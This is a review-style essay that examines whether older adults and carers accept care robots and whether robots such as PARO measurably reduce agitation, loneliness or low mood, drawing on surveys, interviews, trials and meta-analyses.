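Acceptance also depends on the task, which a single score for "the robot" does not show. Tavares de Carvalho, Raimundo and Piçarra (2026), in *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults*, combined statements from the Almere model with two lists of everyday tasks that clinicians use to judge how independently someone can live. They analysed 217 online questionnaires, mostly from the Lisbon area. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents most favoured a robot that cleans the house (4.19) or does the laundry (3.99). Managing medication scored 2.92, just below neutral, although the study's summary lists it among the accepted tasks. Keeping the respondent company scored 2.53 and help with bathing 2.27.

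These averages mostly reflect young people's views, because 123 of the respondents were aged 18 to 29 and only 26 were 62 or over. The youngest group rated help with bathing 1.92, while the oldest rated it 2.93 and rated help with dressing and going to the toilet 3.00. Scores for company hardly differed between age groups. The people closest to needing care may therefore object less to a robot that washes them than to one that keeps them company, though 26 people are only weak evidence for this.

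Respondents tended to agree that a robot could help lonely people and those who live alone (3.51), but not that they would like one for company themselves. The youngest group found robots scariest, at 3.51 compared with about 2.3 in the oldest group. Most respondents had never dealt with a care robot, and none of the 20 Almere statements the team kept is about planning to use one. The study therefore measures attitudes and does not estimate how much different factors contribute to the intention to use a robot.

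Ruf and colleagues studied an older group of 142 people in Switzerland, with an average age of 73. Participants watched two silent videos, one of a robot bringing water to a woman in a retirement home and one of a robot washing a bedridden woman. After each video, they saw pictures of other robots and marked which of 60 emotion words described their reaction. On average, they chose 8.3 negative words after the water video and 12.3 after the washing video.

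The robot's appearance made a difference. With the most machine-like robot, the number of negative words rose from 9.0 for the water video to 14.6 for the washing video, but with an android, which looks almost human, it rose only from 8.7 to 9.8. In the Portuguese study, too, about half of the oldest group chose Nadine, a robot that looks like a woman, for help with bodily care. However, all participants in the Swiss study saw the water video first, so the order may explain part of the difference between the tasks.

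Care workers also prefer to do the most intimate tasks themselves. Parviainen, Turja and Van Aerschot (2018), in *Robots and Human Touch in Care*, surveyed 3,800 elder care workers in Finland, using a scale from 1 to 10. Demonstrating light exercises scored 6.47. Help with moving around the home scored 6.24 if a person controlled the robot remotely and 5.40 if the robot worked alone. The corresponding scores were 4.57 and 3.93 for help in the toilet, and 4.41 and 3.85 for bathing and dressing.

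The Finnish workers were happier for a robot to lift heavy materials than to lift patients, and they were much less keen on a stretcher that moves patients by itself. Parviainen and colleagues point out that a nurse who walks beside a patient on the way to an operation can also offer comfort. The workers saw a use for robots in threatening situations, where they might prefer some distance from the patient. The survey is from 2016, and most respondents had to imagine the robots.

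### One device, several roles

People can disagree about a robot even when it does the same tasks for each of them. For *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden*, researchers in Manchester interviewed 13 people aged 60 to 70 in a simulated living room. Each person tried two of four devices with the same abilities: a voice built into the house, an Alexa speaker, a robotic cat named Kitty and a humanoid named Ziggy. A participant might ask whether she had taken her asthma medicine, or the device might start a conversation about how often she went to the toilet.

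The researchers sorted the reactions by whether the person would tolerate a relationship with the device and whether it left her feeling independent.

| Role | Relationship | Independence | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Unwelcome | Kept | Alexa, house |
| Pet | Welcome | Kept | Kitty, Alexa |
| Carer | Welcome | Reduced | Kitty, Ziggy |
| Warden | Unwelcome | Reduced | Ziggy, house |

The same device can provoke opposite reactions. One woman described Ziggy as "a remote carer" with her best interests at heart, while another felt threatened because she could not tell what it would do next. One person's view may also change within a morning. She may see a device as a tool when it answers her question about asthma medicine, but as a warden when it brings up her visits to the toilet. A questionnaire would average the two reactions into a middling score that fits neither.

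Whether people see a device as a carer or a warden seems to depend largely on how much control they have over it. One participant wanted a lot of control over how often a device spoke unprompted. In Heerink's experiment, 88 older people watched videos of a robot in a home, and the most popular version adapted to the user but left her in control. The 13 interviews cannot show how common each role is, and none of the interviewees had lived with the devices. People in their eighties who need daily help may also have a different view of when a carer becomes a warden.

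A resident's acceptance may not decide whether a care home keeps a robot. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that staff deal with many of the alerts, and that relatives often set up and repair the equipment in private homes. If a system adds to their work, they may switch it off even if the older person likes it. The review, which is mainly technical and contains no survey of its own, recommends measuring false alarms per day, recovery time after a fault, and staff workload. These measures could reveal why people abandon a robot after months, which a questionnaire about the next few days cannot do.

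Survey results can be hard to interpret even when staff have worked with the robot. Leoste, Lubi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Social Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing Care*, tried a wheeled robot named Temi for two weeks at a nursing clinic in Tallinn, where it guided visitors, delivered goods and patrolled. Of 45 staff, 20 filled in the questionnaire beforehand and only five afterwards. All five considered the robot safe, and four were willing to advocate using such robots, although they said it had done little to make their work easier. The staff who did not reply may have been busy, or they may have liked the robot less.

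## Does missing emotional ability put people off?

Many older people and carers say they would not want a care robot because it has no feelings. They can mean quite different things by this, so a robot with more convincing emotions might not win them over. When researchers in Israel showed 527 older people either a warm robot or a cold one, those who saw the warm one liked it more but were no keener to use it.

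### What 67 people in Switzerland said about Pepper

*Does Humanness Matter?* (Mihailov and Wangmo, 2025) drew on interviews with 27 people aged 65 or over, 23 professional carers and 17 unpaid family carers. The interviews averaged 96 minutes and covered several kinds of technology, with Pepper as one example.

One older person said that "above all, it has no feelings, no human emotions", and added that nobody could implant them. A professional carer argued that anyone who responds to another person and takes their feelings seriously is already in a relationship with them, and that "the machine will never be able to build a relationship". Another older person thought it would be "a cold thing" to have standing in front of you. A relative also described the robot as cold, but meant that it feels cold to the touch.

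Manufacturers can address some of these complaints but not others. They can heat a robot's body, as Groove X does with LOVOT. Better software might help with the worry of one professional carer, who expected Pepper to mistake a resident with dementia for an aggressive person and respond in the wrong way. That worry is about empathic behaviour. The complaint that Pepper has no feelings of its own is about felt empathy, which no manufacturer can remedy. Pepper's makers had already designed it to infer emotions from faces and voices and to use body language, so the interviewees were talking about a robot that had some emotional features.

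Other comments were about the need for human company more than about Pepper itself. One older person said that "a human being is a social being and needs other people", and several could not imagine robots replacing human carers. Yet many interviewees suggested tasks for it, such as doing the laundry or bringing food and tablets, which might give staff more time for residents. Some thought it could talk to lonely people in nursing homes, where staff are too busy to do so. One relative said that her parents' generation might be very glad of a robot if the alternative was no care. One older woman would even prefer a robot to a human carer for help with washing.

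Mihailov and Wangmo explain why the word "human" matters so much in these interviews by calling humanness a dual character concept, which both describes something and sets a standard for it. "Father" is another such concept, since a man who neglects his child is a father in the biological sense but not in the sense that includes love and guidance. Likewise, a nurse who mocks a resident is human, but people who praise human care do not mean care like hers. Interviewees who preferred a human carer to a robot were mostly thinking of a good carer. Very few said that a pleasant robot would be better than an unsympathetic carer.

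The interviews show which objections exist, but not how common each one is, because Mihailov and Wangmo did not count them. They also selected the passages that dealt with human care, which made this objection more prominent. Above all, the interviewees were judging an example raised by an interviewer, not a robot they had lived with.

### Refusing a robot for other reasons

*Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Sirizi, Sabet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 16 studies with 284 older people who had mild cognitive impairment or dementia, 320 carers and 27 healthcare providers. It lists "emotional disconnect" as one of several barriers to using robots, citing two of the 16 studies. Some users saw the lack of facial expressions, eye contact and genuine emotion as an obstacle to forming a bond. The other barriers include privacy, cost, fear of breakdowns, the work of looking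 after the robot, a childish appearance, and the feeling of not needing one yet.

In a study by Dosso and colleagues, people with dementia and their carers assessed three robotic pets. Of those with dementia, 62 percent found the robots useful, but only 29 percent said they would use one if they owned it. Separately, 29 percent doubted that the robot could express emotions or understand others. Even if all the doubters were unwilling to use one, at least 42 percent of the group were unwilling without having that doubt (100 − 29 − 29). Many of them saw no need for a robot.

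Opinions can also change once people meet the robot. In *Robots Humanize Care* (2015), van Kemenade, Konijn and Hoorn compared what Dutch carers feared with what happened when a few older women met a robot. They showed 43 professional carers short films of robots that lift people, monitor them or keep them company, and discussed the films with them in groups. Of the carers' 93 comments on moral questions, 40 were about harm, and 25 of those concerned robots that help with physical tasks, which might drop or squeeze someone. With monitoring robots, the carers worried most about lost human contact. "Often, I am the only one they see throughout the whole day," one said. They worried least about companion robots, although these are the ones that simulate feelings they don't have. Most of the carers already knew PARO, and one said of a contented resident that "it doesn't matter anymore that it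 is not alive".

The women lived alone and were in good health. They met Alice, a robot with a girl's soft, expressive face and a plastic body, first in the laboratory and then about five times at home. A film crew recorded the visits for a documentary. The women were distant at first, partly because Alice spoke badly. Later, one showed it photographs of her son, who had moved abroad, and others sang with it or watched sport beside it. When they found that Alice couldn't walk, one said that many people of her generation couldn't either. The researchers asked about moral concerns, but the women raised none.

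This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers were developing Alice themselves, the women had agreed to appear in a film, and nobody measured their attachment. The carers were also thinking of people frailer than these women. Alice's face could express emotion, so the visits cannot show how the women would have responded to a robot without an expressive face. They suggest that someone who enjoys a robot's company can stop minding its lack of real feeling, a concern people readily raise in interviews.

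### A warm robot and a cold robot make tea

*Reflecting the Self* (Besser, Zeigler-Hill and Mazuz, 2026) reports the best test of whether emotional behaviour makes people want a robot. The researchers recruited 637 people in Israel and removed 110 whose answers looked extreme, inconsistent or careless, though leaving them in gave much the same results. The remaining 527 were aged 66 to 86.

Each person watched one of two videos, a little over a minute long, in which a humanoid robot called Novi helps an older person make tea. The researchers made both with AI video tools and randomly assigned who saw which. In the warm version, Novi speaks gently and keeps eye contact. It remarks that the person's hands are trembling a little and adds, "take your time, I'm right here with you". In the cold version, it speaks in a flat voice, looks away and says things like "Acknowledged. Preparing tea."

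Participants imagined themselves in the older person's place and then rated the robot on scales from 1 to 7. Six statements, including "The robot seemed to value me as an individual", measured perceived recognition, the sense of being noticed, acknowledged and valued. Recognition averaged 4.45 for the cold robot and 5.20 for the warm one. The warm robot also scored higher for likability and human-likeness, but the two did not differ reliably in how intelligent or safe they seemed, or in how much people intended to use them.

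Intention averaged 5.04 for the cold robot and 4.95 for the warm one. Given the spread of the answers, the true effect of warmth is probably between a 0.4-point decrease and a 0.2-point increase. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least for this robot and this task.

### Why liking did not turn into wanting

Besser and colleagues split the effect of warmth into two parts. One part runs through recognition: the warm robot makes people feel noticed, and people who feel noticed rate the robot more highly. The other part, called the direct effect, is whatever warmth does to the rating when recognition stays the same. The sum is:

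total effect = (warmth → recognition) × (recognition → rating) + direct effect

The table works this out for all five ratings. The researchers did not print the sums, but they follow from the published coefficients.

| Rating | Cold robot | Warm robot | Through recognition | Direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likability | 5.50 | 6.07 | 0.34 × 0.60 = +0.20 | +0.03 | +0.23 |
| Human-likeness | 3.69 | 4.33 | 0.34 × 0.52 = +0.18 | +0.04 | +0.22 |
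| Intelligence | 5.83 | 5.78 | 0.34 × 0.43 = +0.15 | −0.17 | −0.02 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.79 | 0.34 × 0.37 = +0.13 | −0.11 | +0.02 |
| Intention to use | 5.04 | 4.95 | 0.34 × 0.34 = +0.12 | −0.14 | −0.02 |

The coefficients are in standard deviations. Each is half the difference between the two videos because the analysis codes the cold robot as −1 and the warm robot as +1. Doubling the sum and multiplying by the rating's standard deviation gives the difference between the average ratings. For intention, this is 2 × −0.02 × 1.78, or about −0.09 using the unrounded sum, which matches the gap between 5.04 and 4.95.

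For likability, nearly all the benefit of warmth came through recognition, and no negative effect offset it. For intention, the gain through recognition was smaller, and a negative direct effect of about the same size cancelled it out. The researchers suggest that some viewers may have found the warmth artificial or felt that the robot was getting too involved. The remark about trembling hands is a plausible cause, since it shows the person that the robot is watching her and has noticed a weakness. However, the researchers didn't ask viewers about any of these explanations.

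There is also a statistical reason to distrust the negative part. The videos were assigned at random, but how recognised people felt was not. People who are fonder of robots will tend to report both more recognition and more intention to use one. Two women could each score 5.2 for recognition after seeing different robots. The one who saw the warm robot would be average for her group. The one who saw the cold robot felt noticed by a machine that would not look at the person it was serving, so she is probably unusually fond of robots and would want to use one anyway. Comparing the two women makes the cold robot seem more desirable than it was.

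If such differences between people explain part of the link between recognition and intention, its true strength is below 0.34 and the direct effect is closer to zero. With a link of 0.10, for example, the effect through recognition would be +0.03 and the direct effect −0.06. The total effect would still be −0.02, because it depends only on the random assignment. The finding that warmth did not increase intention is therefore much better supported than the researchers' claim that the cold robot was the more desirable one "once perceived recognition and narcissistic traits were accounted for".

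The cold robot also showed some empathy. Six psychologists, social workers and similar professionals rated how much empathy each version expressed, from 0 to 100, and gave the warm robot 88.3 and the cold one 47.5. Viewers' average recognition score for the cold robot was slightly above the middle of the scale. The experiment therefore compares a lot of warmth with a moderate amount, and doesn't show how people would respond to a robot with none. The cold Novi also did what the person had asked, and someone who wants a cup of tea may reasonably find a curt robot good enough.

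The participants also had little need of company. Their average loneliness score was 22.6 out of 100, and 72 percent were married. A widow who hardly sees anyone might care more about how a robot speaks to her. Likability may also matter more to her, since it would be most of what she wanted from the robot. In the Almere model, a robot's sociability affects people's intention to use it only by making it more enjoyable, so sociability has little effect when the robot is for a task that nobody does for pleasure.

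In an older experiment, Goetz and colleagues (2003) also found a mismatch between what people liked and what they did. People exercised with a robot that was either playful or serious, and they preferred the playful one but exercised more with the serious one. A designer who tests only how much people like a robot's manner could therefore pick the version that works less well.

### People who dislike being outdone

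Besser and colleagues also looked at two sides of narcissism, admiration and rivalry. People high in admiration seek praise and agree with statements such as "I am great". People high in rivalry are quick to feel slighted and agree with statements such as "I want my rivals to fail". These are ordinary personality differences, not diagnoses, and the average rivalry score was only about 2 on a scale from 1 to 6.

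People higher in admiration felt more recognised, whichever robot they saw. Among those who saw the warm robot, people higher in rivalry felt less recognised, while among those who saw the cold robot they felt slightly more recognised. The researchers had instead predicted that coldness would put these people off. They now suggest that eye contact and sympathetic remarks make an exchange more personal, which gives a guarded person more chances to feel judged or patronised. That may be right, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

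In the model, rivalry reduces the gain in recognition from warmth but reverses it only at very high scores. The gain is 0.34 − 0.15 × *r*, where *r* is how many standard deviations a person is above average on rivalry. At *r* = 1 the gain is 0.19, a little over half the gain for someone of average rivalry. Warmth lowers recognition only when *r* passes 2.3, a rivalry score of about 3.6, and few participants can have scored that high. People higher in rivalry were also slightly more inclined to use the robot, whichever version they saw. They thought the warm robot less intelligent, but were not put off using it.

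Based on these results, the researchers recommend that robots start with a neutral, respectful manner and let users turn on a more expressive one. This is a sensible precaution, but their experiment had no neutral robot, only a warm one and one that avoided eye contact, and participants could not choose the robot's manner.

### A smiling examiner

Field studies of expressive robots often report high acceptance. *Social robot in service of the cognitive therapy of elderly people* (Cavallaro, Perillo and colleagues, 2024) is a good example. The researchers programmed Furhat, a robot head with a face projected onto it from inside, to give tests of memory, attention and language. They chose it because they thought earlier robot examiners had lacked empathy. Furhat followed people with its eyes, smiled, asked their names and used them.

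The team tested 26 people aged 60 or over in one day at a psychologist's office. Each spent about 14 minutes alone with the robot. Afterwards they rated 15 statements from 1 to 5, including these:

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Communicating with the robot was simple | 4.83 |
| I had little anxiety and did not feel judged | 4.75 |
| I enjoyed interacting with it | 4.33 |
| I concentrated more than I would with a human examiner | 4.25 |
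| I would do cognitive exercises with it daily | 3.91 |
| Sometimes I felt that it understood me | 3.58 |
| I would feel more comfortable with a human examiner | 2.42 |

These scores are high, but the study had no comparison robot with a blank face, so it cannot show that Furhat's expressions caused them. Participants also got drinks and a friendly welcome before the test and met their relatives after it, which may have raised the scores. The order of the scores is more informative, because participants agreed much more strongly that the robot did not judge them than that it understood them. Struggling to count backwards from 100 in sevens is less stressful in front of an examiner who has no opinion of you, so a lack of feeling may be part of the robot's appeal for this kind of test. Even so, participants differed widely on whether they would have been more comfortable with a human.

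The robot did upset two people when it failed to catch a dead spouse's name and asked them to repeat it. A person with poor hearing might have done the same, but would probably have noticed the effect and apologised. The fault was in the speech recognition, and an expressive face could not have fixed it. Four more people did not finish the test because they spoke in dialect, which the robot could not understand. The team left them out of the results, so the averages cover only people the robot could understand.

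Cavallaro and colleagues also mention a study by Thunberg and colleagues (2022), in which older adults who met Furhat as a therapist had relatively low acceptance of it and relatively negative attitudes to robots afterwards. The robot's face was equally capable of expression in both studies, so acceptance must have depended on something else, perhaps the role, since people expect a therapist to care about them but only need an examiner to be fair and clear.

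In a longer trial of a similar task, Luperto, Romeo and their colleagues put a robot in the homes of ten people for at least ten weeks. It supervised cognitive tests and worked questions into everyday activities. The users generally accepted it and did not find it too intrusive. The sample was small, but ten weeks, unlike 14 minutes, is long enough for the novelty to wear off.

### Residents who expected less of the robot

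Anyone who thinks that missing emotional ability puts people off would expect those who credit a robot with more of a mind to be readier to use it. Stafford (2013), in *The contribution of people's attitudes and perceptions to the acceptance of eldercare robots*, found the reverse at a retirement village in Auckland. The study also appeared in a journal as *Does the Robot Have a Mind?*

The 25 participants had an average age of 86. For two weeks they could use a wheeled, touch-screen robot that took blood pressure, gave medicine reminders, made phone calls and offered music and memory games. Eleven used it and 14 did not. Before the robot arrived and again after it left, they rated its mind on two scales that psychologists use for people, animals and machines. The scales were agency, which covers abilities such as memory, planning and self-control, and experience, which covers the capacity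 to feel things such as pleasure, pain and hunger.

Residents who stayed away from the robot gave it 22.3 for agency on a scale from 6 to 42, while those who used it gave it 14.5. The two groups did not differ reliably in their ratings for experience, meaning how much they thought the robot could feel. The agency scale includes the ability to recognise emotions, so the residents who stayed away, if anything, expected the robot to be better at this.

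Stafford suggests that a robot that can plan but cannot feel might seem indifferent to a person's welfare, or even dangerous. If so, a lack of feeling puts people off only when they also believe the robot has a mind capable of acting on its own. Designers could then make a robot more acceptable by making it seem either simpler or kinder.

Experience with computers may also explain the result. The residents who used the robot had more of it than those who didn't, scoring 3.4 against 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 8, and they had better attitudes to robots from the start. Someone who has never used a computer may be wary of the robot and also overestimate what it can do, without either causing the other. The comparison of agency scores includes only the 11 people who answered everything.

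Among the users, the pattern reversed. Those who saw more agency or more experience in the robot were keener to use it again, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.62. There were about ten users, so the true correlations could be anywhere from near zero to about 0.9. Believing that a robot has a mind might frighten people off before they use it but attract them once they know it. Alternatively, people who enjoyed using the robot might have attributed more agency and experience to it as a result.

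In another of Stafford's experiments, 20 people aged 55 to 71 typed messages to a robot running ELIZA, an old program that imitates a therapist. The robot's screen showed a human face, a silvery mechanical face or no face, and participants had no clear preference. The volunteers were few and mostly university-educated, so the result isn't conclusive, but removing the face, the most obvious channel for emotion, did not seem to put them off.

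### Twenty daughters and sons

Some objections would remain however much a robot's emotional abilities improved. For *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care For ADL-Dependent Older People*, AboJabel and Abo-Rass (2025) interviewed 20 Muslim adults in northern Israel who spent an average of 27 hours a week caring for a parent who had difficulty with daily activities such as washing, dressing or eating. The interviewer read them a story about Dahlia, a 70-year-old widow whose three children use a robot to help look after her. The robot does housework, fetches things, entertains her and reminds her to take her medicine.

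Eighteen of the 20 interviewees opposed using a care robot for any task, even for a few hours, and some grew irritated at the mention of it. The main reason people gave was that parents who raised their children deserve to have those children look after them. One daughter said, "A piece of metal doesn't take care of one's mother", which on its own could be a complaint that robots are cold. A son said that people who use robots for this "want to throw their parents away". He is objecting to what the children do, and his objection would apply equally to a charming robot.

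One daughter explained why she would not accept a robot even for cleaning. When she cleans her mother's house and then leaves, her mother is sad, because she wanted to talk about her life, the grandchildren and the neighbours. The cleaning is the occasion for a visit, and a robot would take that occasion away however well it cleaned and however much emotion it displayed.

The interviewees did not object to technology in general. They liked the idea of sensors in the home, although few knew how to get them. A fall sensor cannot take the place of a daughter's visits. The two who would consider a robot wanted it to do physical work while their children kept visiting. One said a robot could cook Dahlia's meal, as long as her children were there to eat it with her.

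But filial duty does not explain everything the interviewees said. If the children could not cope, the interviewees preferred a paid carer or even a nursing home to a robot, and they explained that Dahlia would have people to talk to in a nursing home. A robot that talked well might therefore compare better with a paid carer, but the interviewees would still object that the children had gone.

These findings come from interviews of about 20 minutes on a fictional case, and most of the interviewees had never heard of care robots. They may also have felt that a good son or daughter ought to refuse one. The parents, some of whom might have liked a machine to clean the floors, were not interviewed. AboJabel and Abo-Rass recommend teaching families about the technology to reduce negative attitudes. That could help with the fear of malfunctions, which the interviewees also mentioned, but if a person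 thinks it wrong to hand over her mother's care, her objection does not come from misunderstanding the robot.

### Telling the reasons apart

When people reject a robot because they say it has no feelings, this is most likely to be the real reason if feeling is what they wanted from the task. A man who would like to talk about his late wife may want a listener who is sorry that she died. Even if he had visitors every day, he might still not want to tell a machine. The participants in Wenger and colleagues' experiments who chose a human's reply over an AI's, even though they rated the AI's replies higher, seem to have wanted something similar. A more expressive robot will not satisfy him, because it only imitates empathy better and he wants empathy that is felt. He may change his mind after living with one, as the women who met Alice did, but it is reasonable for him not to want to.

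If the same person also objects to a robot that vacuums or carries trays, its lack of feelings can hardly be the reason, since people accept dishwashers, which have no feelings either. In such cases, "it has no feelings" often expresses a fear that the robot will replace human visits. The Dutch carer who was the only visitor of the day stated that fear openly, as did nearly a third of the older people in the Kyung Hee survey in Seoul. Someone with this fear may find a warmer robot more threatening, because a council or a busy son could more easily convince themselves that it is enough company.

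People who refuse a care robot may mind that it cannot feel, or they may fear losing family visits. The simplest way to find out is to ask whether they would accept the robot if their daughter came as often as she does now. Someone who then says yes was probably worried about the visits, while someone who still says no, but would accept a robot for the laundry, probably does mind that it cannot feel. Neither answer is proof, because people do not always know their own reasons, and an older parent may not want to seem to be demanding visits.

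None of these studies varied how much human contact came with the robot, but Besser and colleagues' method would make this fairly easy. Researchers could tell half the viewers of each video that Ms Cohen's family will keep visiting as before, and the other half that the robot is there so that the family can visit less often. If this information had a larger effect on people's intention to use the robot than the robot's manner did, a council with a limited budget would do better to guarantee the visits in writing than to pay for a kinder voice.

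## Comfort: what trials and care homes show

Comfort here means measured or observed relief, such as less agitation, loneliness, low mood or distress. It has to be measured separately from acceptance, because a robot may do no good for people who accept it and may calm someone who would never have agreed to it on a questionnaire.

### What the scales count

Researchers mostly rely on the following measures. On the first four, a higher score is worse.

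| Measure | Who scores it | What it counts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agitation: Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory, short form | Care staff | How often 14 behaviours, such as hitting, pacing or screaming, occurred in the past two weeks | 14 to 70 |
| Loneliness: UCLA Loneliness Scale | The older person | How often the person has 20 feelings, such as lacking companionship | 20 to 80 |
| Low mood: Geriatric Depression Scale, short form | The older person | Yes-or-no answers to 15 questions | 0 to 15 |
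| Quality of life in late dementia: QUALID | A carer who knows the person | 11 visible signs, such as smiling or crying | 11 to 55 |
| Observed engagement and mood | Trained coders watching video | Time spent looking at, touching or talking to the robot, and time showing pleasure, anger or sadness | Varies |

The agitation scale measures behaviour that disturbs other people, so a man who sits silent and miserable all day gets the lowest possible score, as does a man who is content or asleep from his medicine. Video is more direct, but it covers only a few minutes, and a person looking at a robot may be puzzled rather than comforted.

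### The same seal, switched off

Suppose a woman with dementia stops pacing after a nurse puts PARO, the robotic seal, in her lap. Its cries and movements may have soothed her, but so may its fur and weight, its novelty, or the nurse's visit. If a trial compares PARO only with usual care, the measured effect of the robot includes all of these.

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) separated some of them in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*. They recruited 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes around Brisbane, Australia, and assigned whole homes at random to three groups, because residents of the same home would soon have come across each other's seals. In nine homes, 138 residents got an active PARO for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. In ten homes, 140 residents got the same seal with its robotic features disabled, so it did not move, cry or respond. The remaining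 137 residents had their usual care. A public research council paid for the trial, and PARO's inventor, Takanori Shibata, lent five of the seals.

A research assistant handed over the robotic seal with the same short introduction each time and left the resident to do as she liked with it. In earlier studies someone had stayed to encourage the residents, so nobody could tell how much of the benefit came from that person.

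Comparing the switched-off seal with usual care measures the effect of softness, novelty and a brief visit, while comparing the two seals measures what movement, sound and response add. The table gives the improvement for the first-named group in each comparison, and an asterisk marks differences that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Improvement | Active over switched-off | Active over usual care | Switched-off over usual care |
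|---|---|---|---|
| More looking at the seal | 13.1* | – | – |
| More positive talk | 3.6* | – | – |
| More pleasure | 0.8 | 1.1* | 0.3 |
| Less time with a neutral expression | −0.5 | 3.1* | 3.6* |
| Less agitation on video | 1.3 | 3.3* | 2.1 |
| Less agitation on the staff scale | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The figures in the first five rows come from video and appear to be percentages of a 15-minute session. If so, residents looked at the active seal for about two minutes longer than at the switched-off one, and they showed pleasure for about ten seconds longer with the active seal than with usual care.

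The seal's active features clearly drew attention, but it is much less clear that they gave comfort. Only the active seal reduced agitation on video by more than chance would explain, but the direct comparison does not show that it worked better than the toy. The difference was 1.3 in the active seal's favour, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.7 in the toy's favour to 4.2 in the active seal's.

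The staff scale is even weaker evidence, because many staff did not fill in the form. The paper lists changes for only 209 of the 415 residents. The team filled gaps by repeating the last score it had, which makes real changes harder to detect. In the week-ten results alone, residents with the active seal scored 3.9 points better than those in usual care, but that too could be chance.

Part of the pleasure comes from novelty. The next table shows how much each score rose during a session, compared with the 15 minutes before it.

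| Rise during a session | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure, active seal | 6.2 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Pleasure, switched-off seal | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Looking, active seal | 27.9 | 21.7 | 20.8 |
| Looking, switched-off seal | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.5 |

In the first week, residents took far more pleasure in the active seal than in the toy. By week five, the difference was so small that it could have been due to chance, but in week ten residents still looked at the active seal more than twice as much as at the toy. Five weeks after the sessions ended, hardly any effect of either seal remained.

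Even a clear advantage for the active seal would not prove that its emotional expression was responsible. Switching PARO off stops its cries and its response to stroking, but it also stops its movement, and a moving flipper attracts attention whether or not anyone sees it as affection. Separating the effects of emotional expression and movement would require a third seal that moved at random.

However, residents who used the active seal showed slightly more anger than those in usual care in weeks one and five. The videos suggested that a few people accounted for this, and that they were angry because the seal had interrupted them, other residents kept handling it, or someone took it away.

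*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a study of a ten-week PARO programme in which people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation benefited more. The researchers recommended reserving PARO for people with low to moderate agitation, which excludes the people whose distress troubles staff most.

Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy animal may serve well where money is short. Care homes have good reason to consider one, since a toy is far cheaper than a robot and needs no charging. But the trial's estimates had wide ranges, so it did not prove that the toy and the robot work equally well.

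### What the newest reviews add up to

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into one estimate. Because trials use different scales, reviewers divide the difference between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

The most recent large review is Kim and Jeon's *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (2026). They found 34 randomised trials with 2,476 people, including children, and could pool 20 of the trials. Their results for the outcomes closest to comfort are below, and positive numbers favour robots.

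| Outcome | Trials | People | Pooled effect | Plausible range for the average | Plausible range in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural and psychological symptoms | 6 | 650 | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 | −0.42 to 1.30 |
| Agitation | 4 | 484 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 | −0.26 to 0.89 |
| Depression | 7 | 620 | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 | −0.36 to 0.76 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 472 | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 | −0.86 to 1.16 |

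The last column matters most to a home thinking of buying a robot. All four of its ranges include zero, so a robot could have no effect or do harm in the next home even if the average effect across past trials is positive.

An effect of 0.32 means little until someone turns it back into points. In the Australian trial, the standard deviation on the 14-to-70 agitation scale was about 10, so:

points = effect × standard deviation = 0.32 × 10 ≈ 3

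The average resident in that trial started at about 30 points. A three-point drop could mean that three of the 14 behaviours each became one step less frequent. People on the corridor would notice if one of these was screaming, but perhaps not if all three were kinds of fidgeting. The plausible range for the average runs from about one point worse to seven points better.

Only the result in the first row is statistically significant, and it lost significance in five of six cases when Kim and Jeon left out one trial at a time. All four agitation trials in the second row are also among the six in the first, and three of them contribute results from the same scale to both rows. One of these three, by Petersen and colleagues, measured anxiety. Its published table and abstract don't make clear whether symptoms rose or fell, and Kim and Jeon assumed that they fell.

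The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low for the first row and very low for the rest. No trial had a low risk of bias, mainly because participants knew whether they had a robot. The review also contains minor errors, including a passage that attributes the Australian agitation result to a different trial.

Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sound more confident in *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia*. They reviewed 15 reports with 705 participants and found that robots reduced agitation, with an effect of 0.36 from four studies, and anxiety, by 1.9 points in two studies with 102 people. They found no clear benefit for depression or quality of life. An older analysis listed in *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* found an effect of 0.38 on agitation. The three agitation estimates are close, but Kim and Jeon are less sure of theirs, largely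 because their method accounts for the limited evidence from only four trials. Their interpretation is the safer one.

None of these averages isolates the effect of emotional behaviour. Fan and colleagues included only trials that compared a robot with standard treatment. For their agitation estimate, Kim and Jeon used the Australian trial's comparison with usual care, not its comparison with a switched-off seal. In that trial, the active seal beat usual care by 1.9 points, and the switched-off seal accounted for 0.9 of them. If that proportion held elsewhere, about half of the three points would come from having something soft to hold and someone to bring it, but the figures behind the proportion are too uncertain to rely on.

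The review *Animal-assisted and robotic animal-assisted interventions within dementia care* lists three ways live or robotic animals might help: by giving people something to talk about with others, offering a meaningful activity, and evoking the feelings people have for animals. A convincing display of emotion seems important only for the third.

### Loneliness and robots that talk

Most of the agitation trials tested PARO with people who have dementia. Researchers usually measure loneliness by asking people questions about themselves, so they tend to study those with clearer memories, often using robots that talk.

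In Murayama and Takase's trial, where people wrote the robot's replies, loneliness fell by an extra 3.1 points, roughly the same as changing three of the 20 answers by one step, say from "always" to "sometimes". The plausible range is 0.4 to 5.9 points. The team had planned the trial around a figure of 7 points from an earlier PARO trial. General well-being also improved, by 1.9 points on a 25-point scale, but depression did not clearly change. The participants exchanged messages with the robot about five times a day on average, so this was a modest gain from fairly regular contact with people.

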